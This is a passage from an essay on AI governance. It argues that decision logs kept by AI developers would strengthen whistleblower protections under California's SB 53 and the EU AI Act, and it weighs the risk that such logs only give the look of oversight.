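Employees are often the only people who know that an entry is missing. SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing or managing the most serious risks. A developer may not retaliate against them for telling the authorities about a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. In the EU, general whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and people can report directly to the AI Office.

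A log would make these protections more useful. Without one, an employee may be able to say only that the company was careless, which managers can easily dispute. A log would let her tell a regulator that staff cancelled a virology test on 6 March and that the log has no entry for it, which an investigator could check in an afternoon. If she objected at the time, the dissent field would also show that her concerns came before she fell out with her manager.

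The protection has gaps. A salesperson who discovers that a customer received a model with its filter switched off may not count as protected staff under SB 53. An employee who reports a missing entry in a voluntary log might not be protected either, because leaving it out isn't in itself illegal. A developer could close this second gap by promising, in the framework it publishes under SB 53, to keep a log. The law would then require it to keep that promise, and a missing entry could be a violation that employees could safely report. Many companies are unlikely to make the promise, because it would expose them to legal risk.

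Public statements by staff can matter even without a formal report. California's complaint quotes current and former OpenAI employees who warned of a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic loss of control. But a general warning cannot show which safeguard somebody waived, so regulators would still need the records.

### A log that passes for oversight

The best argument against decision logs is that they could reassure people without reducing risk. A developer could publish hundreds of entries, each with a reason, a name and an expiry date, while its executives approved the same launches as before. Journalists would call the company transparent, and overworked regulators would turn their attention to companies with no log. Politicians might treat the log as a substitute for stronger rules. This has some precedent in California, where the governor vetoed an earlier bill with mandatory audits and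 the state settled for SB 53.

A director who relied on Blue Bell's minutes would have read an outside firm's praise for the company's sanitation and nothing about the positive listeria tests. A director with no minutes at all might have asked more questions. Brundage and colleagues worry that AI audits could likewise turn into a "checkbox exercise". An auditor's approval would make an empty log look even more convincing.

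Defenders of logs can reply that long system cards already look like oversight. A log entry is easier to prove wrong, because it names a requirement and a date by which the company will meet it. Blue Bell's minutes also became evidence against the directors because of what was missing from them. But outsiders read the minutes only after a deadly outbreak and a lawsuit, so this reply makes a stronger case that logs help assign blame than that they prevent harm.

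It is harder to tell whether logs would displace stronger rules, because no government has required logs for AI. Logs could also make those rules easier to enforce, because an auditor with a list of omissions would know where to start. To limit the risk of false comfort, regulators could refuse to accept a log in place of a required evaluation or mitigation. Each published log could also show its assurance level at the top, or carry a plain notice that nobody outside the company has checked it.
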